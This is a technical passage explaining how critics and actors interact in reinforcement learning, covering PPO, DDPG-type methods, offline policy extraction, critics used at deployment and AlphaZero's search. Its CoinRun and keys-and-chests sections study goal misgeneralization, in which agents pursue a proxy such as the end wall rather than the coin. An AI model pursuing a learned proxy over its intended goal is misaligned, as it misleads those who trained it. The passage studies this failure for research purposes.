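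Later work suggests that part of the trouble is too little critic training. The usual explanation for why PPO beats the older A2C-type update is that clipping keeps the policy close to its previous version. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found that standard PPO regularly exceeded the clipping limit on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because a sample past the limit has no gradient to bring it back. Variants that respected the limit performed worse. PPO also updates its critic more often. Ten passes over 2,048 steps in groups of 64 make 320 updates, against 10 if each pass uses the whole batch. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO on whole batches, the critic's errors grew large and the policy failed. When they gave the older method more critic updates and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on all the standard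 robot benchmarks. Critic training can therefore largely determine how good an agent is, even if the finished agent never uses the critic.

A critic's accuracy can be checked more cleanly in language models, because a researcher can stop an answer at any point, let the model finish it many times and average the results. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) used 256 continuations per state. The PPO critic's predictions scattered widely around these averages, especially for states with middling chances of success, and its error generally grew as the answer got longer. At the last position measured, it ranked pairs of states correctly 78% of the time, compared with about 94% for a critic trained with privileged information. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that the critic's estimates spread more widely around the group average in the first pass over new data, when the answers are new to it, than after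 it has trained on them. This resembles the gap Ilyas and colleagues found between training data and fresh data.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, which found that critics miss the changes in value within an answer, traces part of the problem to the loss. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in an answer has the same target R. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

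average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the answer

For a correct answer, with R = 1, a critic that outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the solution progresses has a loss of 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A critic that outputs 0.5 throughout has a loss of only 0.25, even if the rising estimates are the true values. With enough data the true values would still give the lowest loss, because states worth 0.8 appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so the flattening results from limited training. It also occurs outside text: in FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew and the training budget stayed the same.

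In this setup, a token's advantage is R minus the critic's value at that point, so if the value hardly changes over an answer, every token gets nearly the same credit, much as it would from GRPO's group average. Applying the critic's loss to only three widely spaced positions per answer cut its error against the sampled values by 36% early in the answer, 11% in the middle and 21% near the end, and the resulting policies scored higher.

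All this evidence comes from states the agents actually reach. Even there, the critic is only a rough guide to an agent's goal, and goal misgeneralization concerns states where nobody has checked the critic's accuracy.

### The CoinRun critic

The best-known study of such states is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin beside the end wall. When the coin was placed anywhere else, the agents generally ran past it.

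The researchers also tested what the critic had learned by taking 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaging the critic's output at each stage. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Discounting alone cannot explain the rise, since at γ = 0.999 a coin 100 steps away loses only about 10% of its value. Presumably the critic had also learned that an agent near the end is unlikely to die before reaching it.

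The researchers mapped how sensitive the critic's output was to each pixel to see which parts of the image mattered. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers treat these maps with caution because they sometimes showed buzzsaws, which kill the agent, as having a positive effect. They conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still have had some influence.

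The agent ran through the permeable wall all 114 times, which suggests that the actor had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. In the episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, the critic's estimate peaks at about the 35th step, just before the wall, and the agent keeps moving right as the estimate falls. They conclude that the critic had learned a proxy for the coin and the actor a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

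### Is it a proxy of a proxy?

The phrase suggests a chain in which the critic learns to value the wall, the actor learns from the critic, and something is lost at each stage. The training settings make this plausible, since most of what the actor learned about a distant coin came through the critic. But an actor trained only on real returns would probably also have learned to run right, because the coin was on the right in every training level. The actor and critic may therefore have learned their proxies in parallel. Retraining with λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the actor still ran through the wall, it would not have needed the critic's proxy to learn that behavior.

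It is also unclear what an actor that agreed with the critic would have done. Langosco and colleagues expected it to stop at the wall or come back to it. In the original corridor, the value is highest in cell 4 because one more step right earns 10. An agent that chose its moves by looking one step ahead with that critic would step right from cell 4, toward the predicted coin. Moving past the peak is therefore consistent with the critic's estimates, but failing to return is not, since by then the predicted reward has not come and the estimates behind the agent are higher than those around it.

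But those later estimates come from beyond the end wall, where the agent sees images unlike any it trained on. The critic's estimate might drop there because the images are unfamiliar, rather than because it assigns a higher value to being at the wall. Similarly, the actor might keep moving right out of a habit that the unfamiliar images didn't disrupt. A single kind of intervention doesn't provide enough evidence to call either the wall or moving right a goal.

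The evidence is also narrow because Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in four environments but examined the critic in only one, with one algorithm and one network design. Examining the critic in their keys-and-chests game might well have given a different result. The agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Each new key led to a reward during training, so a critic should have learned to raise its estimate with every key, and the actor and critic could easily have both treated keys as a proxy for reward.

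In one well-trained agent, the critic's ranking of states wrongly predicted where the agent would go in every case the researchers checked. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is among PPO agents in general.

### An agent that may not see the coin

If the critic's output doesn't change when a coin appears, the coin may be missing from the features the critic reads. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence for this while studying a different problem. They trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and let it hand control to an expert agent, trained with randomly placed coins, whenever it seemed uncertain. They ran each method on 1,000 test levels.

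When uncertainty in the actor's action probabilities triggered requests for help, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when the coin was in front of it. Asking at random moments worked better.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide only whether the original agent or the expert should act. One took the raw screen as input and chose the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the activations in the next-to-last layer of the original agent's policy, and it chose the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It mostly chose the expert around ledges, where the coin often lay in the test levels. From these results they infer that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

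That reading is reasonable, but the test is indirect. The second helper did very well with its ledge strategy, so it may have gained little from extracting a faint coin signal even if there was one. A probe trained to detect the coin from the same activations would be more decisive. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so some information about the coin was apparently reaching the actor. The two groups trained separate agents, and the amount of coin information may vary between agents.

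Whether the critic can detect a coin that the actor misses depends on how the network is built. If both heads take their input from a shared layer that no longer encodes the coin, neither can respond to it, whatever its own weights have learned. That would explain why the critic gave the same estimates with and without a coin. It would also explain why training either head could not have fixed the problem, since the wall predicted the reward just as well and neither loss pushed the shared layers to encode both. If the critic has its own network, the actor's failure to respond to the coin is no evidence about the critic, which might still detect the coin perfectly while the agent runs past.

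The shared design is worse for using the critic as a warning signal. When the agent passes the coin, the value estimate doesn't change, and the first sign of trouble comes at the far wall, when the level doesn't end.

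## Actors trained to maximize a critic

PPO's critic scores actions that the agent has already taken. Another group of actor-critic methods, common in robotics, trains the actor to output the action with the highest Q-value, even if the agent has never tried it. Such an actor follows its critic much more closely than a PPO actor does. The deployed agent normally runs the actor alone, so its actions can still differ from the ones the critic rates highest.

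### Following the slope of Q

When actions are continuous, a Q-learning agent has to search for the best one at every step. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains a second network, the actor μ(s), to output that action directly, one for each state. The critic Q(s,a) takes the action as an input. Both networks train on a memory of past steps, as in DQN, so the method is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps that earlier versions of the agent took.

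The critic's target resembles DQN's, with the actor's action in place of the maximum:

y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

The actor's weights θ move along a product of two gradients:

∇_θ Q(s, μ(s)) = ∇ₐQ(s,a) × ∇_θ μ(s), with the first factor evaluated at a = μ(s)

The first factor is the slope of Q as the action changes. The second is the effect of the weights on the action.

Suppose a small car is heading for a post. Its action a is a steering angle from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). Steering right is the short way round the post, and steering left is the long way. The critic's estimates change in a straight line between these points:

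| Steering angle a | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

If the actor outputs a steering angle of 0.2, Q is 4.2 and its slope with respect to the angle is 16, so the update turns the steering further right. Repeated updates move the output to 0.5, even if the car has never steered at that angle. A PPO agent would first have to sample a sharper right turn and collect a better return than its baseline.

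DDPG's actor update contains no reward, so everything the actor learns about the task comes through the critic. An equal error in every Q-value doesn't affect the update, but an error that changes Q's slope with respect to the action does. If the critic's estimates were off by −20a, the slope at 0.2 would be −4 instead of 16, and the actor would steer left into the post. In PPO with λ close to 1, real rewards can outweigh a critic's errors, but DDPG can fix this error only by correcting the critic.

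*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes DDPG as both an actor-critic method and an approximate form of Q-learning. *ACE* (2018) points out that no one had proved that DDPG's updates improve the policy when the data come from other policies.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that Q-values are also overestimated when an actor replaces the maximum, and introduced Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) to reduce this error. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It also adds a little noise to the next action to reduce the effect of narrow spikes in Q, and updates the actor less often than the critics. As *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) notes, the actor is trained to maximize only the first critic, so the second critic does not show what the actor was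 trained to maximize.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, replaced the single action with a probability distribution and added an entropy bonus. The actor in their method, SAC, maximizes the average of

Q(s,a) − τ ln π(a|s), over actions a drawn from π

This is the same as fitting π to a softmax of Q with temperature τ. For the car with τ = 1, a perfect fit would make steering at 0.5 about 20 times as likely as steering at −0.5, since e³ ≈ 20. An observer could then recover differences in Q from the log-probabilities, as in the corridor. But the actor usually outputs a single bell curve, which cannot match a softmax with two peaks.

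Once DDPG, TD3 and SAC agents are deployed, their critics are side predictors, like PPO's.

### Stopping at the lower peak

Suppose the car's actor starts at −0.2 instead of 0.2. Q is 3 there and its slope is −10, so the updates turn the steering further left until it reaches −0.5, where Q is 6. Turning either way from there lowers Q, so the actor stays at −0.5 even though Q is 9 at 0.5, which is a case of value-goal divergence.

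Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, measure this shortfall as

gap = max Q(s,a) − Q(s, μ(s))

For the car, the gap is 9 − 6 = 3. Exploration does not reliably close it. A random turn to 0.5 would make the critic's estimate there more accurate, but the actor's update depends only on the critic's slope at −0.5.

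Jain and colleagues train a second actor on a copy of Q in which every value below that of the first actor's action is raised to match it. For the car, every value below 6 becomes 6, which removes the left-hand peak and leaves only the one at 0.5. They repeat the procedure for a third actor, and the agent executes whichever of the three proposed actions has the highest Q-value. The flattened regions have no slope to follow, so they train the extra actors on smoothed approximations of the modified copies.

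Jain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an actor can fail to maximize its critic. They trained a three-actor agent until it performed optimally, then removed the two extra actors and kept the same Q-function. Performance fell significantly, so the remaining actor was not finding the actions the critic scored highest. On simulated robots, adding actors raised the return from about 1,108 to 3,517 and doubled the inference time.

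Jain and colleagues designed many of their tests so that Q would be rugged, for example by making most of a robot's actions have no effect. On the standard versions of these robot tasks, Q was simple enough for a single actor to do as well as the three-actor method. SAC beat TD3 on the rugged tasks but still did worse than the three-actor method, which suggests that random actions do not remove the problem.

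### Climbing into errors

An actor can also exploit its critic's errors. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded steps. Suppose every recorded driver steered between −0.6 and 0.6, and the critic extrapolates wrongly beyond that range, so that Q rises to 14 at hard right (steering 1), where the true value is 5. An actor at 0.6 would move to 1. An agent that kept driving would get a poor return there and correct its critic, but an offline agent cannot try the action and discover the error.

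When the actor chooses an action whose return the critic overestimates, bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states. The target for the state before this one would contain 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 instead of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes this propagation as a known consequence of choosing actions that the data barely cover.

Designers therefore hold the actor back. The simplest way is to add a reward for imitating the recorded actions, as in DDPG+BC, where BC stands for behavior cloning, the training of a policy to copy its data:

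maximize Q(s, μ(s)) + α ln π(a|s), averaged over recorded states s and actions a

A large α makes the actor copy the data regardless of the critic's estimates, while a small α lets it pursue actions the critic rates highly. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions, and it also needs tuning. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a block-moving task, the fewest actions strayed from the data at a penalty weight of 2, while success peaked at a weight of 10 and fell at higher weights.

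### Copying the better recorded actions

A third solution is to train the actor only on recorded actions and give the better ones more weight. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), which introduced the method known as AWR, each recorded action counts in proportion to

exp(A(s,a)/β)

where the advantage is the recorded return minus V(s), and β sets how strongly the actor prefers good actions. Suppose the data for cell 3 of the original corridor contain equally many steps left and right. With β = 1, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, and a step left has an advantage of −1.71 and a weight of 0.18. The actor learns to go right with probability 1/1.18 = 0.85. This is the same probability as the softmax agent's, because the data favored neither direction.

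Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), also protects the critic by never evaluating unrecorded actions during training. Its Q-target is r + γV(s′), and it trains V on the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error, which penalizes estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two kinds of error, V(3) in the corridor settles where 0.9 × (9 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 7.29), which gives 8.83. Equal weights would give the average, 8.145. The lopsided loss brings V close to the maximum of 9 without taking a maximum over actions that might be missing from the data. IQL then extracts its policy by the same kind of weighted copying.

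In these methods, the actor is never trained on the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions. If Q scored an unrecorded action highest, the actor would have no training signal toward it, so the actor and critic can disagree by design.

Advantage weighting can still move an actor far from typical behavior. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained three actors from the same initial parameters and measured how often each chose actions outside a region containing about 95% of a cloned policy's actions. The rate was 6.8% for the cloned actor, 16.8% for one that maximized Q with a penalty, and 31.3% for one that used advantage weighting. The critic tended to assign higher values to actions outside the region. The weighted actor was not necessarily choosing actions absent from the data, since concentrating on rare but good recorded actions would also take it outside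 the region.

### One critic, several behaviors

Turning a learned value function into a policy is called policy extraction, and the choice of method can matter more than the value function. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this with methods that train the critic without involving the actor, so they could extract several policies from the same critic. They combined three value-learning methods with three extraction methods: AWR, DDPG+BC, and sampling several actions from a cloned policy and choosing the one with the highest Q-value. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the actor separately, across eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

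DDPG+BC did at least about as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and value method. In a simulated walking task with very mixed data, the same kind of IQL critic led to these average scores:

| Extraction method | Score |
|---|---|
| AWR | 99 |
| Best of several sampled actions | 140 |
| DDPG+BC | 191 |

The same critic led to a score of 99 with one actor and 191 with another, so a critic does not determine behavior by itself. A large maze with sparse rewards was an exception to the general pattern, and there the value-learning method mattered more.

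Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. Its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, whereas DDPG+BC can choose actions slightly outside it. A few recorded steps can dominate training, since a step with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². And because every weight is positive, an expressive network with limited data can copy all the recorded actions, including the bad ones.

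To find where the actors go wrong, they also took IQL agents trained offline on six tasks, let them continue learning from new experience, and measured the squared distance between each actor's action and an expert's. The distance often stayed flat on the recorded states, including those held out of training, but fell on the states that the agent itself reached. The distance on those states predicted performance best. The actors had apparently learned about as much as they could on familiar states and were failing on unfamiliar ones.

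The critic could still help there. Park and colleagues tried nudging each action along the frozen critic's slope while the agent was running:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a)

For the car, an actor that outputs 0.3 with β = 0.01 would steer at 0.3 + 0.01 × 16 = 0.46, which raises Q from 5.8 to 8.36. This adjustment, which takes one extra line of code, outperformed ordinary IQL on many tasks, often by a wide margin. On unfamiliar states, then, following the critic's slope often gave better actions than the actor's output. The adjustment would not help an actor stuck at the lower peak, because no nearby action has a higher value.

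Distance to an expert is an imperfect measure when two very different actions are both good, as with the two ways round the post. Park and colleagues also tested only continuous actions. With a small set of discrete actions, the agent can compare their Q-values directly and needs no extraction.

Later work has relied more on using the critic to choose actions at deployment. In the offline setting, *Value Flows* (2025) samples actions from a cloned policy and takes the one to which its critic gives the highest Q-value. When the agent goes on to learn from new experience, the method instead trains an actor to maximize the same critic's estimate, because the designer can then adjust how closely the actor follows the data.

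*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from a robotics company, argues for sampling throughout offline learning. Over 30 simulated tasks with an IQL critic, choosing among a cloned actor's proposals succeeded 68.49% of the time, compared with 47.89% for an actor trained with the critic. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose sampling method usually lost to DDPG+BC, but the result depends on which actor sampling is compared with. With another critic, whose original actor follows the critic's gradient, sampling raised the average over the six environments only from about 51% to 57%, with no gain in two of them.

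### Keeping the critic at deployment

When an agent chooses among sampled actions by Q-value, its critic is constitutive, and the cloned actor may be almost useless alone. These are the success rates, in percent, on a simulated puzzle with an IQL critic:

| Actions sampled per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned actor | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Actor trained with the critic | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

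On a block-moving task, the same researchers also picked one of 32 proposals at random. Success was 6.7%, about the same as the 7.2% for a single proposal, whereas choosing among four by Q-value gave 77.1%. Picking at random is equivalent to replacing the critic with random numbers, so this is close to the test that Neumann and Gros imagined for AlphaZero but did not run. When the Q-value was used to choose among 32 proposals, success fell to 62.4%. A larger sample is more likely to include an action that the critic overrates, and the agent will then execute it.

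In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) left large pretrained robot policies unchanged and added a separate critic, a Q-function trained on recorded demonstrations. At each step, their method, V-GPS, samples several actions from the policy and draws one from a softmax over their Q-values. The softmax temperature sets how much the robot relies on the critic. On six tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 24% to 44%.

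In one of those tasks, the original policy tended to drop a toy mushroom before it was over the cloth. The Q-function gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was in place, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. In simulation, the same Q-function improved all five policies that Nakamoto and colleagues tested, but mostly by a few percentage points. OpenVLA, the largest, went from 24% to 27%, and success fell on some individual tasks. Nakamoto and colleagues expect the Q-function to help little with unfamiliar objects and instructions because they trained it on data from only two types of robot.

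In four simulated tasks, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that success peaked on average at 32 samples but was only marginally higher than with 8 or 16. A step with 32 samples took about 3.5 times as long as a step with one, so the paper recommends 8 for real robots.

A critic can help choose actions even if it doesn't take them as input. The model in *RynnValue* (2026) estimates from images how much of a task remains. A robot policy generates several candidate actions, each with a video of its predicted outcome, and the robot executes the one whose video shows the most progress by the model's estimate.

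Language models offer a clear example of a critic changing roles. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy, and developers usually discard it after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it. Their method, PPO-MCTS, runs a look-ahead search before each token, similar to AlphaZero's, and uses the value network to score the partial texts that the search reaches. The policy's weights stay the same. When the task was to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, ordinary sampling succeeded 52.44% of the time and PPO-MCTS 86.72%. For continuing a positive prompt in a negative tone, the figures were 65.28% and 91.09%. A toxicity score fell from 0.188 to 0.124.

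Using the same value network to pick the best of 50 finished texts hardly helped, with success rates of 51.47% and 65.62%. The critic was still constitutive in this setup, because it determined which text the user saw. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that the search, with 50 simulations per token, would be about 100 times slower than ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of it reduces the slowdown.

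### How much room remains

A deployed DDPG or PPO actor picks actions without using its critic, so its behavior is compatible with any value function. When the critic chooses among actions sampled from the policy, the behavior is compatible only with value functions that rank the executed action first among those samples. The estimates for actions outside the samples can still take any value. For example, if the car's policy proposes −0.5 and 0.1, with Q-values of 6 and 2.6, the car executes −0.5 and takes the long way round, even though Q is 9 at 0.5.

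The chance of missing the critic's favorite action depends on the policy that proposes the candidates. If the policy proposes an action near the favorite with probability p, then at least one of N independent samples will be near it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.05, this is 5% with one sample, 34% with 8 and 81% with 32. For p = 0, it is zero for any N. To find out which part is failing, *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separately measures whether the candidates include a successful action and whether the scoring rule recognizes it.

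Some methods use the critic without taking its top choice. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses the critic's gradient to adjust a robot's action while a frozen policy is still generating it, so the result need not match any sample. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the robot executes an average of its sampled actions, weighted by a softmax of their Q-values. For the car, with proposals of −0.5 and 0.5 and a temperature of 3, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the average is a steering angle of 0.23. The critic is constitutive here, even though the Q-value of that action is 4.7, lower than for either proposal.

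A constitutive critic's mistakes also affect behavior. Liu and colleagues warn that a tampered value model could lead a language model to produce harmful text it would not otherwise have written. A critic that learned a proxy could misdirect behavior without any tampering. Using the CoinRun critic to choose actions might have kept the agent near the wall, but would have brought it no closer to the coin.

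## How AlphaZero and MuZero combine a policy prior with a value head

A robot that picks the best of 32 sampled actions uses its critic to score actions it could take immediately, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero applies its value estimates to positions several moves ahead, hundreds of times before each move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules and trained it on games against itself. It then lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

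AlphaZero's network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The policy prior p gives each possible move in a position a probability. The value head's output v estimates the result of the game from that position, on a scale of −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Both affect the choice of move, and the length of the search determines which has more influence.

### One search, step by step

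Before each move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations using Monte-Carlo tree search. The root is the current position, and each move leads to a further position. For every move a from a position s, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a) and the prior probability P(s,a). It runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in training.

Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. In every position it takes the move with the highest score. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write the score as

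Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(ΣN(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)), with the sum over all moves b

The first term favors moves that have led to good positions so far. The second term, the exploration term, favors moves with a high prior and few visits, and the constant c sets how much this term counts.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree, stores the priors for its moves and sets their visit counts and Q-values to zero. It then goes back up the path, adding 1 to each visit count and including the network's value estimate, v, in each average Q. The sign of v alternates between levels because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. If the new position ends the game, AlphaZero uses the actual result in place of v.

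After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / ΣN(b)^(1/T)

With a temperature of 1, the agent plays each move with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it, as AlphaZero does in training. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move. The value head affects the choice of move only through its effect on these visit counts.

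Q averages the value estimates of all the positions the search has reached through a move, so any single estimate has limited weight. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in the estimates therefore tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs instead pass the best score up the tree, along with the largest errors, much as the maximum in Q-learning selects overestimates.

### Two moves, eight simulations

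Suppose a player can choose between two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and a value of −0.2, and move B has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.5, so the move with the higher prior has the lower value. The constant c is 1.25, and untried moves have a value of 0. For simplicity, every simulation through a move returns the same value, whereas a real search would reach new positions each time. Both scores start at 0, and the search breaks the tie by choosing A, which has the higher prior.

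| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.250 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.354 | B | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.377 | 0.717 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.467 | 0.667 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.545 | 0.640 | B | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.616 | 0.622 | B | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.682 | 0.610 | A | 3 | 5 |

After two simulations, A has both visits because of the prior, and the program plays A. After eight, B has five visits to A's three because of the value head's estimates, and the program plays B in a match. If the search continued to 800 simulations with the same values, B would have 761 visits and A 39.

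The intervention test confirms that the value head is part of how the program chooses its move here. If we replace B's value with −0.5 and rerun the eight simulations, A gets seven visits and B gets one, so the program plays A.

Adding 0.4 to both values also changes the move, although it wouldn't affect an agent that compares Q-values directly. Untried moves still count as 0, so A, now worth 0.2, looks better than B until the search tries B. After eight simulations A has six visits and B has two. The effect wears off in a longer search, because the search favors B for its higher value after trying it. The level of the estimate also mattered in AlphaZero's matches, where the program could resign if its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

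### Why the heads are not equally important

As a search gets longer, the exploration term shrinks but Q does not. For move B, the term is 0.35 when the search first tries the move and about 0.01 after 800 simulations. For this reason, Neumann and Gros describe the value head in an appendix as the main influence on AlphaZero's choice of actions and the prior as secondary. They expect a uniform prior to weaken the program's play only somewhat, but a random value head to make it almost random. In the example, priors of 0.5 for both moves would give B seven of the eight visits, so the program would still play B.

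Their illustration leaves out details that determine how close to random the play would be with a random value head. A value head that output 0 for every position would not make play random, because the search would follow the prior. In the example, A would get seven of eight visits. Random estimates do more damage because they differ between positions, and the search favors positions whose estimates happen to be high. Even then, AlphaZero could find a win a few moves away, since the search scores finished games by their true results.

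The prior also matters more when there are more moves than simulations. Go on a full-sized board has 362 possible actions, so a search with 50 simulations would leave most of them untried. With a uniform prior, the search would have no good way to choose which moves to try.

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained agents to cross an 8-by-8 maze with two walls, each with a hole in it, and then moved the holes. The search had a correct model of the new maze, but the network's priors and values came from training on the old one. Removing the prior from the search helped in some mazes where one hole had moved. When both holes had switched sides, the agents did badly with or without the prior, even with relatively large searches.

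The old value estimates kept drawing the search toward holes that were no longer there. The only penalty for bumping into a wall was a little discounting. With γ = 0.95, a path that bumped into the wall ten times still kept 60% of the value the network assigned to that position. Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search to avoid revisiting positions along the same path, reuse the tree from the previous step and omit the exploration term. Their agent then performed almost optimally in all the mazes, even with small searches. Without the ban on repeated positions, its return was close to zero in the mazes where both holes had switched sides. Search can correct the value head's errors, but only if it goes far enough past them to reach the actual outcomes.

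### A loss with no term for agreement

After each game, AlphaZero trains its network by minimizing

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate toward z, the final result of the game. The second moves the prior toward π, the share of search visits each move received. The third, scaled by a small constant k, keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

In the example, A has 0.375 of the visits after eight simulations and B has 0.625, so training raises B's prior from 0.2 toward 0.625. If the player then loses the game, the first term of the training objective lowers the value estimate for the position before the move, whatever happens to the prior.

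No term in the training loss compares the policy p with the value v. Grupen and colleagues point out that the policy head can give a winning move a high probability while the value head predicts defeat from the same position, and they have measured how often the two heads disagree in trained networks.

The search still connects the two heads indirectly. The prior is trained to match the share of search visits each move receives, and those shares depend on the value estimates for the positions after each move. The prior therefore gradually comes to reflect the value head's estimates, but only in positions that come up during training games. In other positions, nothing in training makes the two heads agree, as with PPO's actor and critic.

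### Search as a compromise

The designers of AlphaZero worked out the scoring rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that it approximately solves a known mathematical problem. If y stands for any assignment of probabilities to the moves, the visit shares approach the y that maximizes

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The first part rewards moves with high Q-values. KL(P, y) is a measure of how far y differs from the prior, and is zero when they are the same. The weight λ depends on the total number of visits N:

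λ = c√N / (N + number of moves)

In a long search, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies less and less on the prior. The exact solution is

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For moves A and B, it gives these results:

| Simulations | Weight λ | Share of visits to B | Exact solution for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 62.5% | 65% |
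| 800 | 0.044 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

A search agent therefore falls between two of the earlier designs. With few simulations, it behaves much like an agent with a separate policy, and its value estimates can favor a move it hardly ever plays. With many simulations, it comes close to an argmax agent, and its behavior can differ little from what the Q-values at the root favor. Those Q-values can still be wrong, as they were in the changed mazes.

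The visit shares match the exact solution poorly after two simulations, partly because visit counts are whole numbers. Grill and colleagues also note that a newly discovered good move may need many more visits before its share reflects its value. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, and the modified agent reliably beat the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially when the search was short.

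### Better use of a few simulations

A short search can be worse than the prior it starts from. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose Q-values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the prior gives an average value of 0.2. A search that tries only the two most probable moves misses the third and gets 0.

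Their method chooses the moves to try at random, with help from the prior. It adds a random number g(a), drawn from a bell-shaped curve known as the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each prior probability. It tries the moves with the highest totals, which is the same as drawing moves from the prior without repeats. It then plays the one with the highest

g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(Q(a))

σ increases with Q. Using the same g(a) in both steps avoids counting the prior's preference twice. In the three-move example with two simulations, the best move is among the two candidates 49% of the time. The method then plays it almost every time, so the average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

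Danihelka and colleagues prove that, if the Q-values are correct, the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the prior. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the assumptions behind the improvement.

This design gives the value head more influence in short searches. Danihelka and colleagues multiply Q by the sum of 50 and the highest visit count. With two simulations, the search would try A and B once each, and the gap of 0.7 between their values would be scaled up to about 36. The gap between the logarithms of their priors is only 1.4, so the program would almost certainly play B, whereas AlphaZero's search would play A. If B's value of 0.5 were wrong, the new method would act on the error after two simulations.

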